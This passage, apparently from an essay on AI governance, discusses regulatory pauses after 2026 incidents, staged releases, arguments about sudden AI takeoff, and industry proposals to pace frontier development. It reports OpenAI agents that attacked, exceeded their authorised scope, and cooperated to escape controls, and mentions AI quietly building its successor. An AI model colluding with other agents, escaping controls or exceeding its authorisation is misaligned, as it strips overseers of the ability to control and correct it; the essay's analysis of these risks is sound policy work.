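The effects of the tests are hard to separate from those of the incidents, though. OpenAI introduced the August controls on Astra less than three weeks after it traced the July attack to its own agents. A model that exceeds its authorised scope might well have looked less alarming before that attack. Five decisions by one company in two months can't show what the tests would have achieved without the incidents.

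The pauses after accidents were also short or of uncertain length. The August pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI resumed its largest planned training run on 28 August. Less than a month later it needed another pause, which it said it would end only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Neither pause comes close to the ban that Vredenburgh discusses.

She also raises a moral objection to relying on accidents. Suppose a regulator thinks only a disaster would win support for a ban, and deliberately enforces safety rules loosely in the hope that one happens. On some moral views, this uses the victims as a mere means to protect everyone else. A regulator who enforced the rules loosely for the sake of economic growth would not use the victims in this way, but could not count on an accident bad enough to change people's minds without being the catastrophe itself. The moral objection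 does not apply to learning from an accident that people tried to prevent.

### Learning from each release

Incidents like these can also support the case for releasing AI gradually, which OpenAI has defended for years. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and adapt, and lets developers learn from each system. A company that kept its work secret until it had a very powerful system would have to get everything right the first time.

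OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) identifies the assumption the argument depends on, which is that AI develops continuously. If it does, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. If AI instead develops in sudden jumps, they have to treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to need. OpenAI took this more cautious approach in 2019, when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, but it has since come to treat development as continuous.

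*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, challenges this contrast by arguing that even smooth growth can have sudden effects. In a nuclear chain reaction, each neutron leads to some average number of new ones. If that number is 0.99, a reaction that starts with a thousand neutrons will almost certainly have died out after a thousand rounds. If it is 1.01, each original neutron will have led to about 21,000 on average. Adding a little uranium is enough to raise the number from 0.99 to 1.01, without changing anything about the individual collisions.

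The same page compares humans with chimpanzees. Human brains have much the same parts as chimpanzee brains and are three or four times as large, but only humans have travelled to the Moon. AI that builds better AI could produce a similar jump through feedback. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, another page of the companion, argues that this could happen quietly inside a laboratory, with no earlier disaster to alert anyone.

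The comparison with brains shows that such a jump is possible, but doesn't show much about how likely one is in AI. Yudkowsky and Soares's companion concedes that AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the start, so whatever caused the jump in humans may not cause one in AI. The chain reaction is also a mixed example, because physicists understood it well enough to calculate where the danger lay and to build reactors that stay on the safe side. The companion accepts that people might manage AI this way if they understood intelligence equally well, but argues that they don't.

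The incidents of 2026 show that at least some failures have warning signs before they become catastrophic. OpenAI learned how its agents could cooperate and escape controls, and changed its plans. But others could detect what those agents did, and a system that could hide its actions would be more dangerous.

How much a company learns from a staged release also depends on where the danger arises. A company that releases a chatbot in stages learns how the public uses and misuses it. It learns much less about the dangers of automated research, because it can use a system to build its successor months before any customer sees it. The important steps toward that danger take place inside the company, so someone has to test during those steps and be ready to stop.

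### Proposals to set a common pace

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for others. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, agreed with the aim and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

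Evaluators inside several companies could provide good evidence of how careful each competitor is, which Anthropic's conditional promises lack. They could also track internal models from version to version, so a company could not take a series of small steps unobserved. Their value would depend on whether they could publish their findings and whether anyone had to act on them.

An agreement among companies on the pace of development would address the objection that restraint by one company achieves nothing. Unlike a risk budget, however, it would limit how fast the risk grows but not the total. If the companies halved their speed, they would reach the same danger point in twice the time.

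The extra time is most useful when harm appears late. If the effects of a dangerous release take a year to show, a company that releases a system every month will have released 12 more before it finds out, while one that releases every three months will have released four. Slower releases give people a better chance to notice a mistake before they build much on it, as long as they use the time to look.

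Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied on 15 September that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. A delay by one company can prevent particular accidents. But unless the companies also agree on what to do when one of them goes ahead, each will have to decide alone whether to wait.
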